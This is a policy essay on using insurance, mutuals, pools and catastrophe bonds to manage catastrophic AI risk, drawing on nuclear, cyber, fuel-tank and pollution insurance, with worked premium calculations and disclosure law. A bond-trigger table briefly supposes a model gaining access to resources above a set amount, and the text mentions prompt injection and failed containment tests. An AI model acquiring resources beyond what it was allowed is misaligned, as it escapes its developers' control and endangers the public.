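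American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff who regularly inspect the plants it insures. They use their findings to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. They also share their reports and recommendations with the operator. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the inspections protect the member companies and reinsurers by reducing risk and supplying information for pricing. The engineering staff also help investigate claims, so an operator might hesitate to tell a visiting engineer everything.

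The second large nuclear insurer is a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Utilities founded it in 1980 in response to the Three Mile Island accident the year before, according to its Wikipedia article. NEIL mainly covers damage to plants and the income utilities lose when a plant is shut. It insures essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). Captive International reported in another article that NEIL has its own panel of nuclear engineers and can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after heavy losses.

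NEIL also requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. A utility that left INPO would put its property insurance at risk. INPO normally keeps its findings private, but Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings and INPO took them to the company's board and to the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

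INPO's judgement of a plant also tends to match what the operator pays for liability cover. Trout reports that ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates with INPO's safety index and with the NRC's reports. ANI does its own inspections but keeps in touch with both organisations, so INPO's views may influence ANI's engineers, or the engineers may simply notice the same faults. The correlation suggests that ANI's surcharges follow real differences between plants, but it doesn't show that the surcharges made any plant safer.

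Three Mile Island is evidence against giving the insurers too much credit, because a sole insurer with a direct stake in the outcome did not prevent the accident. The pool had been covering American reactors for about two decades when one partly melted down in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers did help to compensate people. It counts its immediate financial help after the accident among its achievements, and it soon raised its maximum policy from $140 million to $160 million.

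NEIL and INPO did not exist yet, so the accident is not evidence against them. They also don't deserve all the credit for the improvements that followed, because federal regulation tightened in the same years. Some of the evidence comes from the insurers. The NRC acknowledged significant contributions from ANI's experts in a report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act.

The nuclear industry most resembles the AI industry in its market structure. Both have a few large operators, and an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. They are less alike on inspection. Reactors change slowly, so an engineer who has seen many of them can recognize a bad one. Utilities also risked less by letting colleagues into their plants than AI developers would by showing rivals an unreleased model.

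### Davis-Besse

All of these arrangements were in place by 2002, but they failed to catch a serious danger. On 5 March that year, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Acid from leaking tubes had eaten nearly all the way through six inches of steel. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the operator postpone checking the tubes for cracks, which required a shutdown.

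*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of a task force's findings, says that the discovery surprised both the NRC and the industry. ANI, NEIL and INPO are therefore unlikely to have recognised the danger and pressed the operator to act. INPO's private reports may record smaller warning signs, but outsiders cannot check. However, FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plant, later told the NRC that the leak had been detectable before the plant's refuelling shutdown in 2000.

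The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The NRC, the owner and the wider industry all failed to follow up on lessons from other plants, which is work that INPO and a specialised insurer are supposed to do well. FirstEnergy later paid a $5.45 million civil fine and a $28 million criminal fine for withholding information about the event, according to the Toledo Blade (2007). An inspector who relies on an operator's records can miss a great deal when the operator withholds them.

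The insurance claim that followed shows a mutual acting on what it learned. FirstEnergy wanted $200 million from NEIL for the damage. In December 2006, during arbitration, its lawyers submitted a 757-page report by the consultancy Exponent and another firm. The report concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, although FENOC had told the NRC in 2002 that the corrosion had sped up in about 1998 and continued for four years. FirstEnergy would presumably have found it easier to claim for a sudden failure than for four years of neglect.

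On 23 February 2007 NEIL's chief executive, David Ripsom, wrote to FENOC about a "potential safety concern". If the new report was right, cracks might grow faster than the inspection schedules at other reactors allowed for. He wrote that he would not normally make contact about a pending claim, but NEIL, as a mutual, had to consider all its members as well as its own underwriting risk. He asked whether FENOC had considered its duty to report to the NRC and whether it would share the findings with INPO. The letter is public because a FENOC executive sent it to the NRC six weeks later (Pace, 2007, *Submittal of February 23, 2007 letter from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*).

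According to an NRC document, the agency learned of the Exponent report on the day of Ripsom's letter, when FENOC told the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant. The NRC asked for a copy and received it in March. It found little cause for alarm, because the required examinations would catch cracks before they caused serious damage, and the very fast cracking involved one batch of metal that the replacement lid did not contain. FENOC then told the NRC that it stood by its original explanation and that the new reports were expert testimony for the insurance claim. It dropped the claim in December, as Insurance Journal (2007) reported.

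NEIL's letter brought a possible danger from a private dispute to the regulator's attention, though the danger turned out to be small. NEIL may have acted out of concern for its other members, but it also had $200 million at stake. Endorsing the Exponent report would require FENOC to correct what it had told the NRC, while disowning it would make FENOC's insurance claim look weaker. Ripsom wrote the letter ten weeks after NEIL received the report. The letter alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

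In AI liability insurance, the financial motive would mostly favor concealment. NEIL was resisting its own policyholder's property damage claim, so disclosure could help it. A liability insurer usually defends its policyholder against victims' claims, and disclosure could help the victims win. NEIL's concern for its other members is more applicable to AI. If a mutual learned while defending one developer that a widely used safeguard had failed, it would want to warn the others before they had the same accident, though it might well do so privately.

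### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers, proposes bonds for AI disasters. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, this separate company would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. If none happened before the bond ended, the investors would get their money back.

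Reti and Weil think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which could support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Even the higher figure is half the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic here. They expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments required such bonds or investors gained confidence in them.

To encourage safety, the proposal would tie part of the bond's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. An industry consortium or a standards body could compile the index from the work of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits before investors would buy the bonds.

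Investors would need the index because few of them could afford to investigate for themselves. In the opening example, the new test saves the holders of a $100 million bond a total of $180,000 a year, so someone who owns 1 percent of it saves $1,800. Investors would therefore rely on the index for most of the checking, and its quality would depend on who controlled it. Reti and Weil compare it to a credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave many of those securities ratings that were far too high. An index run by a developers' consortium could have the same weakness.

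Trading would create another incentive to look for danger. A hedge fund that discovered a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards could sell its bonds, bet against the company's shares and then publish its findings. It could profit from exposing the flaw even though it couldn't make the developer fix it. Investors who still held the bonds would want the news delayed until they had sold.

The bond also needs a trigger, the condition that releases the money. Reti and Weil describe three types. They call for independent auditing of the criteria but do not say who would hold the underlying data, so the last column below is inferred from how each trigger would work.

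| Trigger | Main advantage and drawback | Who would probably control the data |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate, but slow | The court, relying heavily on the developer's records |
| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources above a set amount | Fast, but hard to define well | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but weakens each company's incentive to take care | Whoever compiles the losses |

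If a measurable event triggered the payout, the developer would have some reason to reveal an accident, because the evidence would release money to pay its debts. But victims could use the same evidence to sue for more than the bond covered, so a developer that expected very large claims might prefer to lose the bond money and keep quiet. Cloud providers or outside monitors could record the event independently if they had access before the accident. Reti and Weil also suggest a mixed design, in which a technical failure moves the money into a holding account and a court later decides whether to pay it out.

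Bonds have an advantage over insurance once a lawsuit begins. A liability insurer often runs the defence, so it can spend its own money to keep evidence from victims. Bondholders would also lose if the victims won, but under this proposal they would have no role in the case. The developer would still have reasons to fight, including its reputation and any damages that exceed the bond.

### Two designs for compulsory insurance

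If developers can choose any carrier, they might pick the one that asks the fewest questions. A law requiring insurance can narrow that choice. The two versions Trout contrasts also differ in which carriers they would accept.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few frontier developers |
| What it covers | A wide range of harms, with many exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
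| Required cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred, if they cover only their parent |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as A or above from AM Best |

Trout expects the broad law to work smoothly but achieve little. Several insurers would compete to sell the policies, while the largest AI companies would use their own captive insurers. One insurance insider told him that an insurer might, at best, set up a working group on catastrophic AI risk and, at worst, would give the job to an employee who was already busy.

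The narrow law would give an insurer much more reason to investigate, but developers might not be able to comply with it. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a high price. That is far short of $2 billion, so a law that also barred captives could stop frontier development because nobody would sell the policy.

Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a compulsory pool if they do not. The mutual would be cheaper because it would return surplus money to its members, and developers could lend it their engineers. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, but still to do better than any other alternative. Either one would probably become the industry's only insurer. The law would require developers to keep buying insurance,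 so the insurer wouldn't lose customers by making them safer.

For this to work, the pool would have to charge each company according to its risk. Trout cites the American oil spill fund as an example to avoid. The fund takes most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one. It compensates victims but gives companies no reason to prevent spills.

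Trout's preferred mutual would struggle to cover losses from a flaw shared by all its members. If one developer caused a $2 billion loss, the five members in the example would pay $400 million each, which the largest could afford. If the same flaw caused a $2 billion loss at all five, the total would be $10 billion and each member would pay $2 billion, the same as if it had no insurance. The mutual would need reinsurance or catastrophe bonds to cover that case. Outside investors would also make it accountable to people other than its members. Trout would rely on the rating requirement to stop developers from pressing their mutual to charge too little.

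By early December 2026, frontier developers did not appear to have formed a mutual or joined a pool, and no legislature appeared to have required them to buy catastrophic cover. Some proposals would supply other parts of the system. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Tsalidis (2026), *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*). Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under this bill, outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department.

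Those reviews could give an insurer much of the information it needs, but an evaluator does not pay for an accident it failed to foresee. AI Frontiers raises that objection to a related plan for private verification bodies, and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance so that an insurer could lose money if the assessment is wrong.

Illinois lawmakers have considered a bill that would remove that stake. Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 and later supported by OpenAI, would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause a catastrophe, according to PPC Land. It covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. An insurer would owe nothing on a claim the bill blocked, so helping to prevent the disaster would not save it any money on that claim.

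## Setting the premium without a record of losses

Where victims can still sue a developer, its insurer has to decide what to charge for the risk. Insurers normally start from past claims. If a car insurer covered 100,000 cars last year and paid 5,000 claims averaging $6,000 each, it can expect to pay about $300 per car next year. It can also charge young drivers more than old ones, because its records show that they crash more often. This works as long as next year resembles the years in the records.

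Nobody has loss records for AI catastrophes, and a few years without a catastrophe would not be enough to estimate the risk. Suppose five developers each go five years without one. If each developer had a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, and accidents at different developers were unrelated, the chance of this clean record would be 47 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, a clean record would be almost certain. An insurer could not tell with much confidence which of these risks it had been covering, and the models would have changed several times during those years.

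The alternative is causal modelling, in which an insurer works out how a loss could happen and estimates the chance of each step. Trout's examples are physics-based models of hurricane damage and models of how a disease spreads. This costs more than counting claims, so insurers do it mainly for catastrophic risks.

### From scenarios to a price

The premium has to cover three costs:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital + expenses

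To estimate the expected loss, the insurer first lists the events that could lead to a very large claim. One might be an attack on a power grid by criminals using the developer's model. With numbers invented for illustration, the insurer might estimate:

- a 30 percent chance that a capable group tries this in a given year
- a 20 percent chance that the group gets past the model's safeguards
- a 10 percent chance that the attack then causes a long blackout
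- a 50 percent chance that the insurer has to pay its full limit as a result

Multiplying these together gives 0.3 percent, or about one full payout every 330 years. The insurer does the same for the other scenarios and adds up the results.

This method lets the insurer check each step separately. If testing shows that attackers get past the safeguards 40 percent of the time, the chance of a payout doubles to 0.6 percent, even though nobody has ever made a claim. Failed attacks also provide evidence about the first two steps. But the last step depends on the courts, so legal work can lower the estimate just as better safeguards can.

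The multiplication will give too low an answer if the insurer takes the 10 percent from the record of ordinary attackers. A group skilled enough to defeat the developer's safeguards is probably better than average at defeating the grid operator's defences too.

The insurer also has to estimate how large the losses would be, and estimates vary enormously depending on what they measure. Trout cites two American estimates for cyber catastrophes from 2023, among others. One put economic losses at $1.1 trillion over five years, and the other put insured losses from an event expected once in 250 years at $30 billion. A policy limit makes the size of losses easier to estimate, because the insurer needs to know only how likely claims are to reach the limit.

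The probabilities in the model come largely from expert judgement, and experts disagree. Suppose three of them consider all the scenarios for a policy with a $1 billion limit and estimate the yearly chance of a full loss at 0.1 percent, 0.5 percent and 3 percent. If the insurer trusts them equally, it uses the mean, 1.2 percent, which gives an expected loss of $12 million a year.

The insurer would have to charge more than $12 million, because it might have to pay $1 billion in the first year and needs capital it can draw on at once. If its investors put up $1 billion and want to earn five percentage points a year more than they would from safe assets, that capital costs $50 million a year. Adding this to the $12 million brings the premium to $62 million, or 6.2 percent of the limit. If expenses such as salaries, taxes and brokers' commissions took a tenth of the premium, it would rise to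 about $69 million.

Most of the premium therefore depends little on how dangerous the developer is. If the developer halved its risk, the expected loss would fall to $6 million, but the insurer could still lose the full $1 billion and would need the same capital. The premium would fall from $62 million to $56 million, a discount of about 10%. A developer that halved the victims' chance of winning in court would get the same discount.

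The experts' estimates of risk differ by a factor of thirty, but the premiums based on them differ by less than 60 percent. An insurer that believed only the most optimistic expert would charge $51 million, and one that believed only the most pessimistic would charge $80 million. This narrower range makes it easier to sell cover without knowing much about the risk. It also means that learning more about the risk changes the price only modestly.

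### Losses that arrive together

Capital costs less per policy when an insurer can use it to support several policies at once. Whether the insurer can do this depends on how likely those policies are to have losses in the same year. Leung and colleagues include independence between losses among their six conditions for a risk to be insurable.

Suppose the insurer covers five developers, each with a $1 billion limit and a 1.2 percent chance of a full loss each year. It expects to pay $60 million a year in total, whether or not the losses are related. If they are independent, two or more will occur in the same year about once in 700 years. A common benchmark is to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 250, which here means $1 billion for all five policies. If instead the only danger is a flaw that all five developers share, there is a 1.2 percent chance each year of losing $5 billion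 at once, and the insurer needs $5 billion in capital.

| What the insurer covers | Expected loss per policy | Capital cost per policy | Premium before expenses | Discount for halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $12 million | $50 million | $62 million | 10% |
| Five developers with unrelated losses | $12 million | $10 million | $22 million | 27% |
| Five developers with one shared flaw | $12 million | $50 million | $62 million | 10% |

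The real situation is between the last two rows. Developers use similar training methods and could be vulnerable to the same attack, but a theft at one company need not affect the others. The more correlated their risks are, the more developers pay for capital and the smaller the share of the premium they can save by being careful.

An insurer that also covers hurricanes and factory fires can spread its capital across risks that have little to do with AI. A mutual that covered only frontier developers could not do this by itself, so capital might be unusually expensive for the type of insurer that Trout considers best at preventing accidents.

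### What insurers would charge

Insurers gave Trout a high price for a few hundred million dollars of cover, about 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. At that rate, a policy with a $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He assumes an average rate of 2 to 3 percent across American property and casualty insurance, but only to estimate roughly how much cover exists.

The 6.2 percent in the example is at the low end of Trout's range, but insurers may not share the example's assumptions about the risk. A quote of 8 percent could come from an insurer that expects to lose 3 percent of the limit a year and needs 5 percent for capital, or from one that expects to lose 1 percent and adds 7 percent because it has little confidence in its estimate. A developer that saw only the total would not know whether better safeguards could lower the premium.

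A cyber insurer has more room to reward a careful customer than an insurer of AI catastrophes would, because expected claims make up more of its premium. Insurers measure their results by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout puts the usual target at 40 to 60 percent and says that a ratio below 40 percent can mean an insurer is charging too much. At a ratio of 50 percent, halving the expected claims would justify a discount of about 25 percent. In the example, the expected ratio is only 19 percent because most of the premium pays for capital.

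Cyber insurers can also spot pricing errors fairly quickly from the loss ratio, since claims come in every year. For a single $1 billion AI policy, the loss ratio would be zero in almost every year, whether the price was right or far too low. In the year of a catastrophe, the claim would be sixteen times the premium.

### How insurers have priced other disasters

Nuclear power is the most encouraging example of pricing with few past losses. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents supported the insurers' figure.

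However, it is difficult to infer an insurer's estimate of its losses from the premium it charges. In the example, treating the whole $62 million premium as expected loss would suggest that the insurer expected a full payout every 16 years, when it actually expected one every 83. The nuclear insurers' apparent pessimism could partly reflect the cost of their capital. They have also been cautious about how much they could lose. American Nuclear Insurers now passes less of its risk to reinsurers than it used to, which Trout takes as a sign of confidence, but after inflation its maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

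Insurers did far worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, they typically included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, although earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Prices rose this much because insurers had lost a great deal of capital and had noticed a risk they had been covering for free. The danger to the airport had not grown that much in a few months.

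Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had models of epidemics and regulators made some of them hold capital against one. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Silent AI cover resembles terrorism cover before 2001, because insurers carry the risk without charging for it. A policy written for AI catastrophes is closer to the nuclear case, since the insurer knows it is covering the risk. But nuclear insurers were estimating the same kind of accident for decades, while an AI insurer's list of scenarios could be out of date within a year.

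Trout also counts cyber insurance as a success. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was 32.4 percent that year, lower than before. Premiums stayed stable until 2019. Even among the insurers with the largest and most complex cyber policies, only the worst-hit few paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017.

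This record looks stronger than it is because the cyber loss ratio leaves out some of the losses from NotPetya. Those losses fell on property policies that insurers had not priced for cyberattacks, and Leung and colleagues trace the idea of silent cover to that attack. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers made money partly by excluding catastrophes or setting low limits for them.

Cyber losses then jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems and gave criminals new ways to deceive them. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge in ransomware claims that began in 2019, before the pandemic, and led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but criminals had already changed their methods in a way that insurers had not predicted from past claims.

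### Do risk-based prices make companies safer?

The best test involves petrol stations. From the late 1980s, American owners of underground fuel tanks had to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that charged a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, however old or rusty the tank was. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

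Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

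Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

Owners responded because safer tanks cost much less to insure. One large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in today's money, and cost at most about $3,000 more. Another insurer refused to cover old bare-steel tanks. Facilities closed at about the same rate in all three states, so closures alone do not explain Michigan's larger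 improvement.

Reported leaks could also have fallen because owners hid them, especially since reporting a leak raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues had no direct count of hidden leaks but give good reasons to think that hiding does not explain the result. Michigan inspected 30 to 40 percent of facilities each year, and inspectors checked the ground when an owner removed a tank. Buyers usually tested the soil before buying a station. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak could be fined $11,000 a day and lose insurance cover.

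These checks would be hard to copy for AI. Leaked petrol stays in the ground where a later buyer can find it, but a failed safety test may leave only records that the developer controls. The fuel insurers also knew which tanks leaked most and how much better tanks cost. Michigan alone had several hundred leaks a year, so they had plenty of evidence about whether their prices were right.

The study has two other limits. Only one state changed its system, so something else that happened in Michigan at the time could account for part of the difference. The study also compares private insurance with public cover at a flat price, so it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

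Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, studied pollution liability insurance in China, where authorities introduced it in different places at different times. They compared how companies' behaviour changed where the insurance was introduced with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. Companies put significantly less effort into treating water pollution after the insurance was introduced, as one would expect from moral hazard. The effect was weaker in regions with strict supervision and at companies that already cared more about the environment.

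Compulsory insurance had a better result in Shenzhen. *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, 2024) compares electroplaters and circuit board makers, which had to buy cover, with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per company a year, or 72 percent. But only about half the companies bought the insurance, and the buyers committed about 0.09 more violations a year than the companies that did not buy it.

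The rule improved behaviour overall, even though insured companies behaved worse than uninsured ones. One likely explanation is that companies, including those not yet insured, expected a bad record to raise the price of their insurance. Having cover then made the insured ones a little less careful, although Cassidy and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive.

Drivers seem to respond to prices as well. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. These volunteers were already safer than average before they were monitored, so other drivers might respond less.

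These studies suggest that insurance makes companies more careful when the premium depends on something the companies can change and an insurer or regulator can check. The highest premium for fuel tanks was ten times the lowest, while in the AI example, halving the risk changes the premium by a tenth. A developer would also have to convince the insurer that the risk had halved.

### Charging by revenue and industry

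Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers will get even that far. Cyber insurers started with little data because the law did not require companies to report most attacks, and companies kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The main exception was the theft of personal data, which state laws required companies to disclose, so most early policies covered only that. Even as insurers built up their own claims files, they often lacked reliable information about which safeguards a customer had when an attack succeeded.

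Insurers also struggled to judge a customer's security from questionnaires. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers based most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry instead. A company that spent money on better security often paid the same premium as one that didn't.

An earlier study of insurers' pricing formulas found more variety, according to its abstract in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017). Many insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted the rate for a company's revenue or assets and its industry, and the more sophisticated ones also considered its security measures. So some insurers tried to reward good security, but this was far from standard practice.

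AI insurance is developing in a similar way. Technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause added. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that insurers price this cover by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. A few specialists test the AI system first. But Joerg Proeve, the insurance consultant who wrote the article, has not seen anyone publicly show how a test result predicts the number of losses, their size, and the total across many customers.

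He also quotes a June 2026 report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". The evaluations measure how a model performs in controlled tests, but losses happen when people use it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who sell AI insurance, say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that there are still no good risk models for frontier AI, and that insurers cannot encourage good behaviour effectively without them. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is trying to build such models.

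Trout accepts much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about cyber insurance, but he thinks crude premiums can still do some good. If the premium rises with revenue, a developer pays more as it sells more. The developer may not make each product safer, but it has a reason to expand more slowly. Trout considers this valuable because he thinks competition pushes developers to release products too quickly and too widely.

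The premiums are probably too small for that. A $62 million premium would be about 0.05 percent of the cash that Anthropic held in June 2026. Even a policy with a $2 billion limit, priced at 10 percent of that limit, would cost only $200 million a year. Trout says the largest developers could afford the premiums under his proposal. Revenue is also a poor measure of the danger, because a model that a developer uses only internally earns nothing from customers but could still be stolen or cause an accident.

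His stronger reply is that an insurer can refuse to sell a policy unless the customer adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers did when they began to require a second login step in addition to a password. He suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in the text it reads. Where the law makes insurance compulsory, a refusal could stop a developer from operating, which matters far more than a $6 million discount. But the insurer still has to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers often demanded common security measures without good evidence about which worked best.

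Insurers that cannot estimate a risk can also decline to cover it. CSIS calls the wave of AI exclusions "regulating by withdrawal", because a company learns nothing from an exclusion about how to become safer.

### When an insurer prefers not to know

Competition can favour the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Suppose three insurers each believe a different one of the three experts. They quote $51 million, $55 million and $80 million, and the developer buys the cheapest policy. If the experts' mean is the best estimate, the winner should have charged $62 million and will lose $11 million a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout suggests that insurers' general dislike of poorly understood risks may be a habit that protects them from it.

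Trout says some insurers in a new and competitive market may deliberately charge too little, to win customers and to collect claims data before their rivals do. This can make sense for small, frequent losses, because the insurer soon learns from the claims whether to raise its price. With catastrophes, the insurer might wait decades for a claim, so it would win customers but learn almost nothing about the risk.

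An insurer that has won a customer this way may not want a careful study of the risk. If it learned that the most pessimistic expert was right, it would need to charge $80 million and would probably lose the customer. The employees who set the price have even less reason to want such a study. With a 3 percent yearly chance of a full loss, there is an 86 percent chance that five years will pass without one, and by then they may have collected their bonuses and moved on. Trout cites a similar concern that underwriters may charge too little to cover asbestos and other harms that take decades to appear, leaving the losses to their successors.

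Sometimes the information costs more than it is worth to the insurer. Suppose a study would show for certain which of the three experts was right, and the insurer would turn the customer down if it was the one who said 3 percent. Without the study, the insurer would sell the policy for $62 million, and in that case the policy would cost it $80 million. The study therefore has a one in three chance of saving it $18 million, which makes the study worth up to $6 million a year for a policy with a $1 billion limit. For a $50 million policy, the largest that Munich Re reportedly sells against AI errors, the study is worth only $300,000.

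Knowing about a weakness can also expose an insurer to liability. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, says that an insurer may be sued for professional negligence if it scans a customer's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it, so it is "better not to know." He thinks the problem is worse for AI because the weaknesses are harder to define and the insurer has no simple fix to recommend.

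Outsiders would have trouble telling whether an insurer had priced a developer's risk or avoided looking at it. American insurers usually file their pricing formulas with state regulators, but surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary insurers decline, are exempt. Trout expects them to write any large policies for frontier developers. A regulator could instead ask the insurer how its quote would change if the developer failed a specific safety test. An insurer with a causal model should be able to give a figure, as in the power grid example, where weaker safeguards doubled the chance of a payout. An insurer that had priced the policy by revenue would have no reason to change its quote.

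## Examining the developer before and during cover

An insurer can change its quote after a failed safety test only if it learns about the test. It might learn from the application form, its own tests, a visit or monitoring during the policy. The form is by far the cheapest of these, but it depends most on the developer's honesty.

### The application and the duty to disclose

The developer's broker answers the insurer's questions in writing, usually with supporting documents. Insurers now ask AI companies for evaluation results, bias tests, rules for human review and model cards (descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, a Help Net Security interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders.

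The law can require a developer to volunteer information as well as answer an insurer's questions truthfully. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, requires each side to disclose any material facts it knows that the other cannot find out. If a developer leaves out such a fact, even by accident, the insurer can rescind the policy, cancelling it from its start. But the state's insurance code does not require either side to share its judgement. A developer would probably have to disclose a failed containment test, but arguably not its chief scientist's opinion that the model was too dangerous to release.

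A developer that must disclose only what it knows has some reason not to look for problems. English law, which governs many policies sold in the London market, addresses this through the Insurance Act 2015, which requires a business to disclose both what it knows and what a reasonable search would have revealed. If the business breaches this duty, but not deliberately or recklessly, and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer can reduce the claim in proportion. For example, if an insurer charged $62 million for a $1 billion policy but would have charged $80 million had it known about a failed test, it would pay 62/80 of a full claim, or $775 million.

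In a large company, the person who fills in the form may not know what every team is running. Halbreich suggests starting several months before renewal and asking each product team what it runs now and what it expects to test or launch during the next policy year. He also advises risk managers to attest only to what they know themselves, and says they can more easily vouch that a company policy exists than that staff follow it.

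That is sensible advice for a policyholder, but it gives the insurer less information. A signed statement that a developer has a testing policy does not show whether anyone tested the latest model.

### How an answer becomes a reason not to pay

Suppose a developer states in its insurance application that two senior engineers approve every release. The policy makes the application part of the contract, and the developer later ships a release that only one of them approved.

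If a developer's answer to an insurer's question is a representation, the insurer can generally use it to contest cover only if it was false when given and would have affected the insurer's decision. If the answer is a warranty, a promise on which the cover depends, then under a strict reading the insurer can refuse a claim after any breach, even one unrelated to the accident. A condition precedent, which the policyholder must meet before the insurer owes anything, can have a similar effect. English law and many American states have softened these rules, but the policy's wording still matters a great deal.

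Rescission goes further than refusing one claim. The insurer returns the premium, and every claim under the policy fails.

In 2022, the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The company's chief executive had signed a form saying that it required a second login step. Travelers told the court that the company used this step only for its firewall and not for the server that the attackers reached. The company agreed to the rescission within about two months.

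The case shows why a false answer is risky for the policyholder. It also shows that the insurer checked the answer after the loss. Suppose a proper examination of a developer costs $3 million and the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year. Examining the developer annually costs $3 million a year, while checking the application only after an accident costs an average of $30,000 a year. If the insurer then finds a false answer, it may be able to rescind the policy and owe nothing. An insurer that can rescind easily therefore needs to know less about a developer before selling it a policy.

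Halbreich recommends that policyholders ask for terms under which a misstatement counts against them only if it was material and made knowingly. Only the people responsible should lose their cover, and the company should lose its own only if certain named individuals knew about the misstatement. The policy should also rule out rescission altogether.

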